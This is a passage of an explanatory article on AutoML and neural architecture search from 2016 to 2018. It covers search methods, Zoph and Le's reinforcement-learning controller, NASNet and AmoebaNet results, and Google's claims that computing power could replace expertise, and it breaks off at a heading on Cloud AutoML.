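# AutoML and neural architecture search as an early attempt to automate machine learning research

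## What AutoML set out to automate

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that chooses machine learning models, their structure or their training settings in place of a person. Neural architecture search (NAS) is the branch that chooses the structure of neural networks. The ideas are old, but from about 2016 to 2020 large laboratories and universities applied far more computing power to them than before, hoping to automate some of the work machine learning researchers do by hand. Language-model agents began doing the same work in 2025 and 2026.

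A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine its output for a given input, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Someone has to choose the network's architecture and hyperparameters before training. The architecture consists of the network's layers, the operation each layer carries out, and the connections between them. A hyperparameter is a setting such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) counts the architecture as a hyperparameter, along with the settings that govern optimization and those that keep a network from memorising its examples. Much of the literature uses separate terms because the tools for searching architectures and other hyperparameters often differ.

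These choices matter more than a newcomer might expect. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment in which Yogatama and colleagues classified product reviews as positive or negative. After a search over seven hyperparameters, logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, got 91.56% of the reviews right. Convolutional neural networks, then the state of the art, got between 91.58% and 92.22%. The result of comparing two methods can therefore depend on which one was tuned more thoroughly.

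### Two steps out of six

In a machine learning project, people pose a question that data might answer, collect and clean the data, choose an architecture, choose the training settings, evaluate the trained network, and work out what the result means. They usually repeat these steps several times. AutoML, as the large laboratories pursued it, automated the choice of architecture and training settings. Software also computes the score that guides those choices, but a person decides what the score should measure.

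According to *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020), an AutoML system starts only after a data scientist has talked to domain experts, often at length, turned their goal into a prediction task and built the training and test sets. Afterwards, the data scientist draws conclusions and makes recommendations, which Karmaker and colleagues consider arguably the most important part of the job and found to be mostly manual. Researchers have also automated parts of data cleaning and feature engineering (turning raw data into informative inputs), but formulating the task stayed with people. *A General Recipe for Automated Machine Learning in Practice* (2023), a review, found only two works that included task formulation in the scope of AutoML.

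Deep learning had already removed much of the labour of feature engineering, because a deep network learns features from raw data. The work then shifted to designing the network. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, therefore presented NAS as the logical next step in automation.

### One optimization inside another

Architecture search has a compact mathematical statement, given here as White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, write it:

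$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

Here $a$ is one candidate architecture, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all architectures the search may consider, and $w$ is the network's weights. $L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$ is the training loss, the error that architecture $a$ makes with weights $w$ on the examples it learns from. $\arg\min_w$ means "the $w$ that makes this smallest", so $w^*(a)$ is the set of weights that ideal training would give to $a$. $L_{\text{val}}$ is the validation loss, the error on examples held back from training. The inner level, on the right, trains the weights of one candidate. The outer level, on the left, picks the trained candidate with the lowest validation loss. The same formula describes the choice of training settings if a vector of hyperparameters $\lambda$ replaces $a$.

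Shukla and colleagues explain the structure with a manufacturer and a retailer. The manufacturer sets a wholesale price, knowing that the retailer will then order whatever quantity maximises the retailer's own profit. Similarly, the outer level of an architecture search controls the architecture but not the weights, which are set by training in response.

Merging the two levels into a single minimisation of the training loss would defeat the purpose of some settings. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of a penalty on large weights, which a designer adds to discourage memorising. Any such penalty makes the training loss worse, so minimising over both the weights and the penalty strength would always reduce the penalty as far as possible, whatever the data. The penalty's benefit appears only on held-back examples. However, a search that compares thousands of candidates on one validation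 set will favour some that were merely lucky there, so an unbiased final figure requires a separate test set that neither level has used.

The nesting also makes the problem computationally demanding, because the inner level has to run each time the outer level evaluates a candidate. According to Franceschi and colleagues, training ResNet-50, a standard image network, on a small dataset takes more than two hours on a modest cloud machine. A thousand candidates of that size would occupy the machine for over 80 days. Search compute is usually measured in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day. Each run normally gives the outer level only a somewhat noisy number, with no indication of which change to the candidate would improve it.

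### The parts of a search

Elsken and colleagues divide architecture search into a search space, a search strategy and a method of estimating performance, and most later writing uses the same division.

The search space is the set $\mathcal{A}$ of permitted candidates. A plain chain of ten layers with five possible operations for each layer gives $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, architectures. If each took two hours to train, one machine would need more than 2,000 years to train them all. Common search spaces range from a few thousand candidates to over $10^{20}$, according to White and colleagues. In classical NAS, people design this space in advance, drawing on a good deal of expertise. If they fill a small space with variations on designs that already work, the search will quickly find something good but probably nothing new. A wide space of primitive operations allows for new designs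 but takes much longer to explore.

The search strategy is the rule for choosing which candidate to try next. It may use random choice, evolution, reinforcement learning or another method, and it must balance refining what has worked so far with exploring untried regions. Performance estimation is how a candidate gets its score. Full training gives the most accurate score but takes the most compute. Substitutes that take less compute include training for fewer passes through the data, on part of the data, or with a smaller version of the network. Some later methods blur the division between search and performance estimation, because they score all candidates with one shared set of weights and search while those weights are still training.

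The same three parts describe the search for training settings. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, go further and treat NAS as a special case of hyperparameter optimization. If they are right, ordinary hyperparameter optimization is the baseline that any specialised architecture search ought to beat.

### Grid search and random search

The oldest of those methods is grid search, in which the researcher lists a few values for each setting and tries every combination. Seven settings with four values each require 16,384 training runs. Random search draws a value for each setting at random from a range, scores the result, repeats until the budget runs out and keeps the best candidate. Bergstra and Bengio (2012) showed in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* that random search is usually better than grid search.

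Their argument starts with two settings, only one of which matters, and a budget of nine trials. A three-by-three grid tests three values of the setting that matters, three times each, while nine random draws test nine different values. A researcher who knew beforehand which setting mattered could lay out a better grid, but the setting that matters differs from one dataset to the next.

To test this on real networks, Bergstra and Bengio repeated an earlier study that had used grid search to tune seven settings of neural networks on eight image datasets. Random searches of 8 trials matched or beat grids that had averaged 100 trials. When they widened the space to include ways of preprocessing the images, many of them harmful, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grid consistently, and with 64 or more it found better networks than the narrower search had. They then fitted a statistical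 model to the scores to estimate how strongly each setting affected the result. Depending on the dataset, one to four of the seven settings accounted for most of the effect. The learning rate was always among them, but the others varied. Random search had more mixed results against a skilled human. On deep belief networks, an older kind of network with 32 settings, it did as well as an expert's combination of manual and grid search on four of seven datasets and better on one.

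Simple arithmetic shows how far random search can get. Suppose a searcher would be content with any candidate in the top fraction $q$ of the search space. One random draw misses that fraction with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance that the best of $n$ draws lies in the top fraction is therefore

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

The chance that 60 draws all miss the top 5% is $0.95^{60}$, or about 0.046, so the search succeeds with a probability of about 95%. This probability does not depend on the size of the space or the number of settings. Reaching the top 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 draws.

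A candidate in the top 5% ranks high within the search space but may still fall far short of the best. If only one candidate in a million is any good, nearly all of the top 5% is useless. But if people have already filled the space with sound designs, the top 5% may perform almost as well as the best. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that this explains why random search did so well in NAS, where repeated experiments on the same few datasets had produced finely tuned search spaces. They also work out when random search fails. If a good result requires each important setting to fall in the right half of its range, then with three important settings one draw in eight qualifies, and 23 draws give a 95% chance of success. With ten important settings, the same chance takes about 3,000 draws. Adding settings that do not affect the result does not change the number of draws needed.

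### Bayesian optimization

Unlike random search, Bayesian optimization uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. It starts with a few scored candidates and fits a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried candidate and how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function then uses each prediction to estimate how useful a trial would be. The method trains the candidate with the highest estimate, adds the result to its records, refits the model and repeats. Making a prediction with the statistical model takes much less compute than training a network, so the method can consider very many candidates for each one it trains.

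A common acquisition function is expected improvement. If $\beta$ is the lowest error found so far and $\hat{f}(\lambda)$ is the model's uncertain prediction for settings $\lambda$, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{\beta - \hat{f}(\lambda),\, 0\}\right]$$

that is, the average amount by which the trial would beat the record, counting a failure as zero. Suppose the record is an error of 5%. One candidate will almost certainly score 4.9%, for an expected improvement of 0.1 points. Another is equally likely to score 4% or 7%, for an expected improvement of 0.5. The method tries the gamble, although its average prediction is worse than the record.

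Franceschi and colleagues list some early successes. In 2012 Snoek and colleagues tuned a small image network this way and cut its test error by 3% compared with the settings a human expert had found. DeepMind used the method on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and raised its win rate in self-play from 50% to 66.5%. But the classic version slows down after a few thousand trials. It also copes poorly with settings that are categories rather than numbers, or that exist only when another setting has a certain value, and architectures have many of both. And it needs the result of one trial before it proposes the next, whereas random search can run trials on hundreds of machines at once.

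### Stopping bad candidates early

Bayesian optimization saves compute by choosing better candidates, while successive halving saves it by stopping bad candidates early. Researchers often do the same by hand, abandoning a training run after a few minutes if the results look hopeless. Successive halving trains every candidate briefly, keeps the best fraction, gives those more compute, and repeats.

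Take 64 random candidates and train each for one epoch, a single pass through the training data. Keep the top quarter, 16 candidates, and train those four times longer, for 4 epochs. Keep the best 4 of them for 16 epochs and the best one for 64. Each round costs 64 epochs, so the whole procedure costs 256, even if every round starts training afresh. Full training of all 64 candidates would have cost 4,096. (The name comes from the version that keeps half.)

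This way of saving compute relies on early scores predicting later ones. It will drop a slow-learning network in the first round, even one that would have ended up best. A variant called Hyperband reduces this risk by running the procedure several times with different starting budgets, which takes modestly more compute.

Successive halving also leaves machines idle, because no candidate can advance until the slowest one in the round has finished, and in the last round only one machine has work to do. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Asynchronous Successive Halving Algorithm (ASHA), which removes the wait by promoting a candidate as soon as it ranks in the top quarter (or another fraction set by the user) of those that have finished the round so far. If no candidate qualifies, the free machine starts a new random one.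 Some promotions are mistakes, because stronger candidates arrive later. Li and colleagues estimate roughly $\sqrt{n}$ such mistakes among $n$ candidates in the first round, a share that shrinks as $n$ grows. The method keeps all machines busy, and they ran it on a task with 500 machines. ASHA still draws its candidates at random, so later comparisons with NAS could use it as a strong form of random search. It also still has to train a few candidates in full, which Franceschi and colleagues note is infeasible for today's large language models.

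### AutoML before 2016

Little of this was new in 2016. Grid search goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher's work on experimental design in the 1930s, and random search and Bayesian optimization were also decades old. The automatic design of neural networks dates from the late 1980s. In 1989 Miller and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which alters and recombines the better candidates, to search for architectures, and trained the weights of each one in the ordinary way. Many later researchers in this field, known as neuroevolution, evolved the weights too, until networks grew to millions of weights and gradient-based training worked better. Meanwhile, people kept tuning by hand because, as the 2011 paper *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* explains, humans are very efficient when only a few trials are possible. Computer clusters and graphics processors made many trials possible,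 and algorithms began to outperform them. Elsken and colleagues credit Bayesian optimization with several successes from 2013 on, including the first automatically tuned neural networks to beat human experts on competition datasets, in 2016.

The first AutoML tools were meant for people outside machine learning. In *Auto-WEKA*, Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012; final version 2013) observed that users of machine learning software were increasingly non-experts who picked an algorithm by reputation and left its settings at their defaults. Their system treated the choice of algorithm as another hyperparameter and used Bayesian optimization to search all 39 classifiers in WEKA, a free software package, and their settings. On 21 datasets, it often did much better than standard selection and tuning methods. In 2015, Auto-sklearn applied the same idea to scikit-learn, a popular Python library.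 A series of AutoML workshops began in 2014, and competitions drew in more people; *Automated Machine Learning* (2020), a review of those years, traces the competitions back to a prediction challenge in 2006. But neural architecture search stayed a minority interest until Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, at Google, used reinforcement learning to train one neural network to design others.

### The two benchmark datasets

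Zoph and Le tested their networks on CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank, which became the two standard benchmarks of early NAS. Both datasets are small, which made it more practical to train the thousands of candidates a search required.

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. The network has to name the class of each photograph, and its score is the error rate on 10,000 test photographs, which would be 90% for random guessing.

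Penn Treebank, in the version that language modellers use, holds about a million words of text from the *Wall Street Journal*. The network reads the text in order and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its score is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of words in the test text and $p_i$ is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came $i$-th. A network that always gave the right word a probability of one in 50 would have a perplexity of 50, as if it were choosing blindly among 50 equally likely words. Lower is better on both benchmarks. In 2018 a leading search method, ENAS, reported an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10 and a perplexity of 56.3 on Penn Treebank, as Li and Talwalkar record. At that level there was not much room left on CIFAR-10: an improvement of a tenth of a percentage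 point is ten pictures.

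## How a neural network was trained to design neural networks, 2016 to 2018

Most of the search methods available in 2016 required a fixed list of settings. An architecture does not fit such a list well, because a deep network has more layers to describe than a shallow one. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) avoided this problem by writing an architecture as a string of choices, which can be as long as the network requires. Recurrent neural networks, which translation systems already used to write sentences, generate a string one item at a time and keep a memory of the earlier items. Zoph and Le used one to generate architectures. They called it the controller and each network it described a child network.

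### Writing an architecture as a string

The child networks for CIFAR-10 were convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture, and each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge. For every layer, the controller chose the height and width of the filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels each) and their number (24, 36, 48 or 64). In some runs it also chose the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. In Le's slides on the method, the string "3; 7; 1; 2; 36" describes an example layer with 36 filters, each 3 pixels high and 7 wide, a vertical stride of 1 and a horizontal stride of 2.

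For each choice, the controller assigned a probability to every option, and the software picked one at random according to those probabilities. The result became the controller's input for the next choice, so the width of a filter could depend on its height, and the tenth layer could depend on the nine before it. The controller was small, with two layers of 35 units. It started with small random weights, which made the options about equally likely, so its earliest designs were close to random.

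The controller also chose which layers to connect. A skip connection carries a layer's output past the layers that follow it to a later one, and the best hand-designed networks of the time relied on them. At each new layer, the controller assigned a probability to every earlier layer, and the software used these probabilities to decide at random which ones to connect. Some of the resulting networks would not have run, so Zoph and Le added repair rules. A layer with no input received the original image, outputs that no later layer used went straight to the final classifier, and the software padded smaller outputs with zeros so that they could be joined with larger ones.

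Without strides, each layer has $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ possible designs, so a network of 15 layers has $64^{15}$, or about $10^{27}$. Fifteen layers also allow $15 \times 14 / 2 = 105$ skip connections. Each can be present or absent, which multiplies the total by $2^{105}$. That makes about $5 \times 10^{58}$ possible networks, while the search trained 12,800.

### Learning from the scores

The software trained each child network for 50 epochs on 45,000 of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and measured its accuracy on the 5,000 others. This accuracy served as the controller's reward. Ordinary gradient-based training could not make use of it directly. Such training works out how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, and there is no tiny change that leads from a filter width of 3 to a width of 5. Zoph and Le turned to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule that Williams published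 in 1992. It needs only the probabilities of the choices and the reward that followed them:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} (R_k - b) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a_{k,t} \mid a_{k,1}, \ldots, a_{k,t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ is the controller's weights, and $J(\theta)$ is the average reward of the architectures it generates. The controller generates a batch of $m$ architectures, making $T$ choices for each. Choice $t$ in architecture $k$ is $a_{k,t}$, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the controller assigned to it, given the earlier choices. The term $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$ is the direction to move the controller's weights to make that choice more likely. $R_k$ is the reward of child network $k$, and $b$ is the baseline, a moving average of the accuracies of previous architectures.

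Suppose the baseline is 0.90. A child network that scores 0.93 is 0.03 above it, so the update makes every choice in its string slightly more likely. One that scores 0.86 is 0.04 below, so its choices become less likely. Without the baseline, the update would make both networks' choices more likely, because accuracy is never negative, and the controller would learn only from the difference in size between the two increases. The updates would still point in the right direction on average, but they would be much noisier.

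The reward applies to the whole string. A sensible filter in the fifth layer of an otherwise poor network becomes less probable along with the network's other features, and recovers only if other networks that contain it do well. This is one reason the method needs thousands of trained networks. Zoph and Le also cubed the accuracy before using it as the reward, which widens the gaps between high accuracies. For example, 0.90 and 0.92 become 0.73 and 0.78. They trained 800 child networks at a time, each on its own graphics processor.

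### Level with the best human designs on CIFAR-10

The final network misclassified 3.65% of the test pictures. The networks with the closest error rates were DenseNets, hand-designed networks in which each layer in a block receives the outputs of all the earlier ones. The table combines the results of Zoph and Le with those in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016), which introduced DenseNets.

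| Network | Weights (millions) | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Search without strides or pooling, 15 layers | 4.2 | 5.50% |
| Search with strides, 20 layers | 2.5 | 6.01% |
| Search with two pooling layers, 39 layers | 7.1 | 4.47% |
| The same network with 40 more filters per layer | 37.4 | 3.65% |
| DenseNet, 100 layers | 7.0 | 4.10% |
| DenseNet, 100 layers, wider | 27.2 | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC, 250 layers | 15.3 | 3.62% |
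| DenseNet-BC, 190 layers | 25.6 | 3.46% |

On this dataset, the search roughly matched expert designers. Zoph and Le compared their network mainly with the DenseNet that had a 3.74% error rate. Theirs was 1.05 times as fast and classified nine more of 10,000 pictures correctly. They also listed the DenseNet at 3.46%, but did not consider it an exact comparison because it saved weights with an extra kind of layer that their network lacked. They left out the DenseNet at 3.62%, which was slightly more accurate than theirs with less than half as many weights. Among networks with about seven million weights, the hand-designed one was clearly more accurate. A different version of the abstract, which Google's research site lists under Zoph (2017), gives an error rate of 3.84% and describes the network as 0.1 percent worse than the best one known.

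That was still a large step for automatic design. Baker, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Designing Neural Network Architectures using Reinforcement Learning*, had tried a similar idea at MIT at about the same time. Their program picked layers one by one using Q-learning, which estimates how good the finished network will be after each possible next choice. The program usually took the option with the highest estimate, but sometimes took a random one. Its networks used only standard layer types and beat hand-designed networks built from the same types. Le's slides list its best error on CIFAR-10 as 6.92%, compared with 5.4% for a large evolutionary search at Google.

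### What people still did

Zoph and Le decided that the child networks would be convolutional, listed the filter sizes the search could choose from, and scheduled the networks to start with six layers and gain two more after every 1,600 samples. They took the settings for training the child networks from the DenseNet work. These choices were made before the search, but people also intervened between searches and after them.

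When strides were added to the controller's options, the search ended with an error of 6.01%, up from the 5.50% reached by the 15-layer network. The larger space still contained designs much like that network, because a stride of 1 was available. Zoph and Le then changed the space by hand. They put pooling layers, which shrink the picture by summarising each small patch, at layers 13 and 24. They grouped the other layers into blocks of three, so that the controller had 13 layers to describe instead of 39, and changed the options for the number of filters to 6, 12, 24 or 36. The error fell to 4.47%.

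After the search, the researchers ran a small grid search over the learning rate and three other training settings. Finally, they added 40 filters to every layer of the design the controller had found, and the error dropped from 4.47% to 3.65%. That gain of 0.82 percentage points is about nine times the network's 0.09-point lead over the DenseNet at 3.74%. The search had allowed at most 36 filters per layer, so every layer of the widened network was outside the search space. Widening a network is a standard way to improve accuracy, and it helped the DenseNets too. Of the two 100-layer versions, the wider had an error of 3.74% and the narrower 4.10%.

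### A cell for reading text

For Penn Treebank, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the formula that a recurrent network applies at every word. The cell computes a new state $h_t$ from the current word $x_t$ and the previous state $h_{t-1}$. The simplest version is $h_t = \tanh(W_1 x_t + W_2 h_{t-1})$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weights. The usual choice in 2016 was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a more complicated human design from 1997 that also passes a memory $c_t$ from word to word.

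Zoph and Le laid out the computation as a tree. Each node combines two inputs, either by adding them or by multiplying them element by element, and then applies one of four simple functions. In their small worked example, the tree has two leaves. The controller chooses addition and tanh for one leaf, and multiplication and ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) for the other:

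$$a_0 = \tanh(W_1 x_t + W_2 h_{t-1}), \qquad a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((W_3 x_t) \odot (W_4 h_{t-1})\big)$$

where $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication. Two further choices say where the old memory enters and where the new memory comes from. Here the old memory joins the first leaf, giving $a_0' = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_0 + c_{t-1})$, and the new memory is the product inside $a_1$. The top node then multiplies the two branches and applies a sigmoid, so that $h_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}(a_0' \odot a_1)$.

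The real search used eight leaves and therefore 15 nodes. Each node has eight possible settings, because there are two ways of combining and four functions. That gives $8^{15}$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$, cells, and the choices about the memory bring the total to about $6 \times 10^{16}$. The search tried 15,000 of them, or one in four trillion.

The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the previous record holder, a hand-designed recurrent highway network. Part of that gap came from size, because the new network had 54 million weights and the highway network had 24 million. A version of the new network with 25 million weights scored 64.0 and ran more than twice as fast as the highway network. Zoph and Le also tried the cell on tasks it had not been designed for. It beat an LSTM of the same size at predicting text letter by letter. In Google's translation system, whose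 settings engineers had tuned for LSTMs, it raised the standard quality score, BLEU, by 0.5 points, which they described as not huge but encouraging.

The cell partly resembled an LSTM, beginning with several sums of the same form. Le and Zoph (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture*, pointed out a multiplication that was uncommon in recurrent networks, perhaps because researchers saw no obvious benefit in it. Human designers had recently proposed a simpler form of this multiplication and argued that it made training more stable.

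The searched cell's lead on Penn Treebank lasted less than a year. As with the product reviews that Yogatama and colleagues classified in 2015, the comparison depended on which models had been tuned. Zoph and Le had run a grid search over the learning rate, dropout and other settings for their best cell. *Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs* (2017) pointed out that they had not done the same for an LSTM, so the tuning might account for much of the improvement. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis and colleagues made the comparison fairer by applying large-scale automatic hyperparameter tuning, another branch of AutoML, to LSTMs, recurrent highway networks and the searched cell. The standard LSTM beat both of the others, which meant that automatically tuning the old design had helped more than automatically searching for a new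 one. A few weeks later, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) reported another plain LSTM, with better regularization, that improved on the record by about one point.

### NASNet: searching for a cell and stacking it

Researchers had to change the search space before they could apply the search to larger images. The standard test for image classifiers was ImageNet, which had about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, much larger than the thumbnails of CIFAR-10. Searching on ImageNet directly would have taken many months, according to *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017). The same team had noticed that the best hand-designed networks repeat a small pattern of layers many times. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), they therefore searched only for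 this pattern, called a cell, using CIFAR-10. To build a network for ImageNet, they stacked more copies of the cell and trained all the weights from scratch.

The controller designed two types of cell. A normal cell leaves the height and width of its input unchanged, and a reduction cell halves them. Cells of the same type within a network share one structure but have their own weights. The ImageNet networks have more reduction cells because ImageNet pictures are larger.

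Each cell consists of five blocks, and the controller builds a block in five steps:

1. It picks an input from the outputs of the two preceding cells and of any earlier blocks in the same cell.
2. It picks another input from the same options.
3. It picks one of 13 operations to apply to the first input.
4. It picks one of the 13 for the other input.
5. It chooses whether to add the two results or to join them side by side.

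Two cells of five blocks therefore take 50 choices. Multiplying the options gives about $2 \times 10^{18}$ strings for one cell and $5 \times 10^{36}$ for the pair. Many strings describe the same network, for instance when they differ only in the order of a block's two halves. White and colleagues put the number of distinct architectures at $10^{35}$. This is far fewer than the $5 \times 10^{58}$ whole networks of 15 layers, and it does not grow with the depth of the final network.

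The new search space relied even more on human knowledge. Zoph and colleagues chose the 13 operations because they were common in published networks. They also fixed the outer stack, the number of cells and the number of filters. The paper's appendix lists smaller decisions. For example, whenever the controller chose a separable convolution (a version that needs fewer weights), the software applied it twice, because this had worked better in preliminary experiments. The team also replaced REINFORCE with a newer and more stable rule, Proximal Policy Optimization. After training 20,000 child networks for 20 epochs each, they trained the best 250 to completion to find the winner. *Neural Architecture Search and Beyond*, a later slide deck by Zoph, lists the need for about 10,000 trials, even in a carefully designed space, among the problems of NAS.

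On CIFAR-10, the largest network, NASNet-A, had an error rate of 2.40%, against 2.56% for the best hand-designed network, Shake-Shake. Both were trained with cutout, which hides a random square of each training picture. Without cutout, Shake-Shake did better, with 2.86% against 2.97% for NASNet-A, so the result was less clear than on ImageNet.

| Network | Origin | Weights (millions) | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | ImageNet accuracy |
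|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyNet | People | 92.0 | 34.7 | 81.3% |
| DPN-131 | People | 79.5 | 32.0 | 81.5% |
| SENet | People | 145.8 | 42.3 | 82.7% |
| NASNet-A | Cells from reinforcement learning | 88.9 | 23.8 | 82.7% |
| AmoebaNet-A | Cells from evolution | 86.7 | 23.1 | 82.8% |
| AmoebaNet-A, enlarged | The same cells | 469 | 104 | 83.9% |

Accuracy here means how often the network's first guess is right. NASNet-A beat DPN-131, the best published hand-designed network, by 1.2 percentage points and used about a quarter less computation. In Zoph and colleagues' own figures, it tied with SENet, a hand-designed network that was then unpublished, while using little more than half the computation. They nevertheless concluded that their networks were more accurate than all human-designed ones. The accuracy advantage was larger among networks small enough for a phone, where a NASNet scored 74.0%,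 compared with 70.6% for MobileNet and 70.9% for ShuffleNet, two hand-designed networks that used a similar amount of computation. The cells also transferred to object detection, which means finding and labelling objects in a scene. With the same picture size and detection method, a system built on NASNet-A beat one built on a hand-designed network by about four points.

### AmoebaNet: evolution in the same space

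A change of search strategy made less difference than the change of search space had. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, kept the NASNet space and replaced the controller with an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with a population of 100 networks with random cells, all trained and scored. Each cycle then runs as follows:

1. The algorithm draws 25 networks at random from the population and takes the most accurate as the parent.
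2. It copies the parent's architecture and makes one small random change. Usually this connects an operation to a different input or swaps the operation for another. Once in 20 times it changes nothing.
3. It trains the resulting child from scratch, scores it and adds it to the population.
4. It discards the oldest network, however good that network is.

After producing 20,000 networks, the algorithm returns the best of them. It has no controller to train, and the choice of parent is the only step that favors better designs. If the algorithm drew one network instead of 25, every network would be equally likely to become a parent, and the procedure would be a kind of random search.

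Earlier algorithms of this type discarded the worst network in the sample. Real and colleagues conjectured that discarding the oldest instead helps because training is noisy, so the same architecture can score differently in two runs. Suppose a mediocre design gets a lucky score that no other network in the population can match. With 25 draws from 100 networks, it has a 22% chance of being in each sample, and it becomes the parent whenever it is. Under the older rule it could stay for the whole search and produce thousands of children, while under the new rule it is removed after 100 cycles, with about 22 children. Its design then survives only if the children, which are trained from scratch, also score well. Real and colleagues tested this explanation in an artificial search space whose only difficulty was noisy scoring, and the new rule did better there too.

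"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, running each five times with the same code and hardware. Evolution improved faster than reinforcement learning at the start. By the end, its networks were about as accurate as those from reinforcement learning and needed less computation. Both methods did better than random search. The best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, had an error of 3.34% on CIFAR-10, against 3.41% for a NASNet-A of about the same size.

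On ImageNet, AmoebaNet-A at its normal size scored 1.3 points higher than DPN-131. Real and colleagues left SENet out of their table because its developers had tested it on a different version of the dataset. AmoebaNet-A's lead over SENet's published figure is 0.1 points. Real and colleagues then set a new record of 83.9% by enlarging the network by hand until the machines ran out of memory. The enlarged network had more than five times the weights of DPN-131, so its result is a poor test of whether people or search algorithms design better cells. Real and colleagues acknowledged that other networks might also benefit from being that large, but they had not managed to train any at that size.

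Real (2018) openly described the human contribution to these searches in *Using Evolutionary AutoML to Discover Neural Network Architectures*. In the earlier evolutionary search, which reached an error rate of 5.4%, the team started from the simplest possible networks and intervened little. Even then, the building blocks, such as convolutions, came from years of research, and Real compared the search to building a house with high-quality bricks. For AmoebaNet, the team also fixed the large-scale structure of the networks, which Real compared to preventing the wall from being placed above the roof.

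Real and colleagues also looked for design rules in the evolved architectures. The surviving cells sent unusually many of their internal results directly to the output, and separate experiments confirmed that this raised accuracy. Work on ResNeXt, a hand-designed network, had already shown the same thing. The team made another network, AmoebaNet-D, by extending the evolutionary process by hand and then optimizing the result for speed. It won a Stanford competition for the lowest cost of training on ImageNet.

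## The promise that computing power could replace expertise, 2017 to 2018

Google presented architecture search to the public as a remedy for the shortage of machine learning experts. The announcements and the press coverage mixed three hopes: that people without expertise could build their own models, that practitioners would spend less time tuning, and that researchers would become unnecessary. People at Google often expressed the first hope and sometimes the second. Hardly anyone said outright that researchers would become unnecessary. That idea came mostly from headlines and reporters' questions.

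### What Pichai and Dean said

In Synced's *A Conversation With Quoc Le* (2018), Le traced the idea partly to a 2014 lunch with Jeff Dean, head of the Google Brain research group. Dean said that deep learning researchers spent much of their time tuning architectures and hyperparameters, and that there must be a way to automate this. By January 2017, Dean was publicly asking whether software could "eliminate the need for a lot of machine-learning expertise", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI Software Learns to Make AI Software* (2017).

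Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the work at the company's developer conference in May 2017. ScienceAlert (2017) reported that he told the audience to think of the candidates as "little baby neural nets", which another neural net sorts through. In Google's accompanying post, *Making AI work for everyone*, he wrote that only a small community had the time and expertise to design neural networks. He hoped that in three to five years hundreds of thousands of developers would be able to design new ones for their particular needs. The post called Google's own method AutoML, although researchers had been using that name for the whole field since at least 2014.

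In *Jeff Dean on building intelligent systems with large scale deep learning*, a talk to startup founders in mid-2017, Dean described the usual recipe for machine learning as data, computation and a human expert who decides which model and learning rate to try. He wanted to replace it with data, perhaps 100 times as much computation, and no expert. He made the same suggestion at Google's TensorFlow developer summit in March 2018, with architecture search as the only example.

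Dean did not explain the factor of 100 in the 2017 talk, but such a number could come from estimates like Le's. Le thought a human expert might need to try about 100 networks, and an algorithm without the expert's intuition might need 10 to 100 times as many. The first search on CIFAR-10 trained 12,800 networks, 128 times Le's estimate for an expert. The factor was about right for this one small dataset, on which the search had roughly matched human designs. It did not count the work people had put into the search space, and nobody knew whether it would hold for other problems.

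In another talk from early 2018, Dean asked whether software could get "the human out of the loop for solving every new problem" (Dean, 2018, *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018*). Such software would replace experts who apply known methods to a company's data, but not the people who invent the convolutions or skip connections that the search combines. Dean added that the search needs a good measure of something its users really care about.

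### Cloud AutoML

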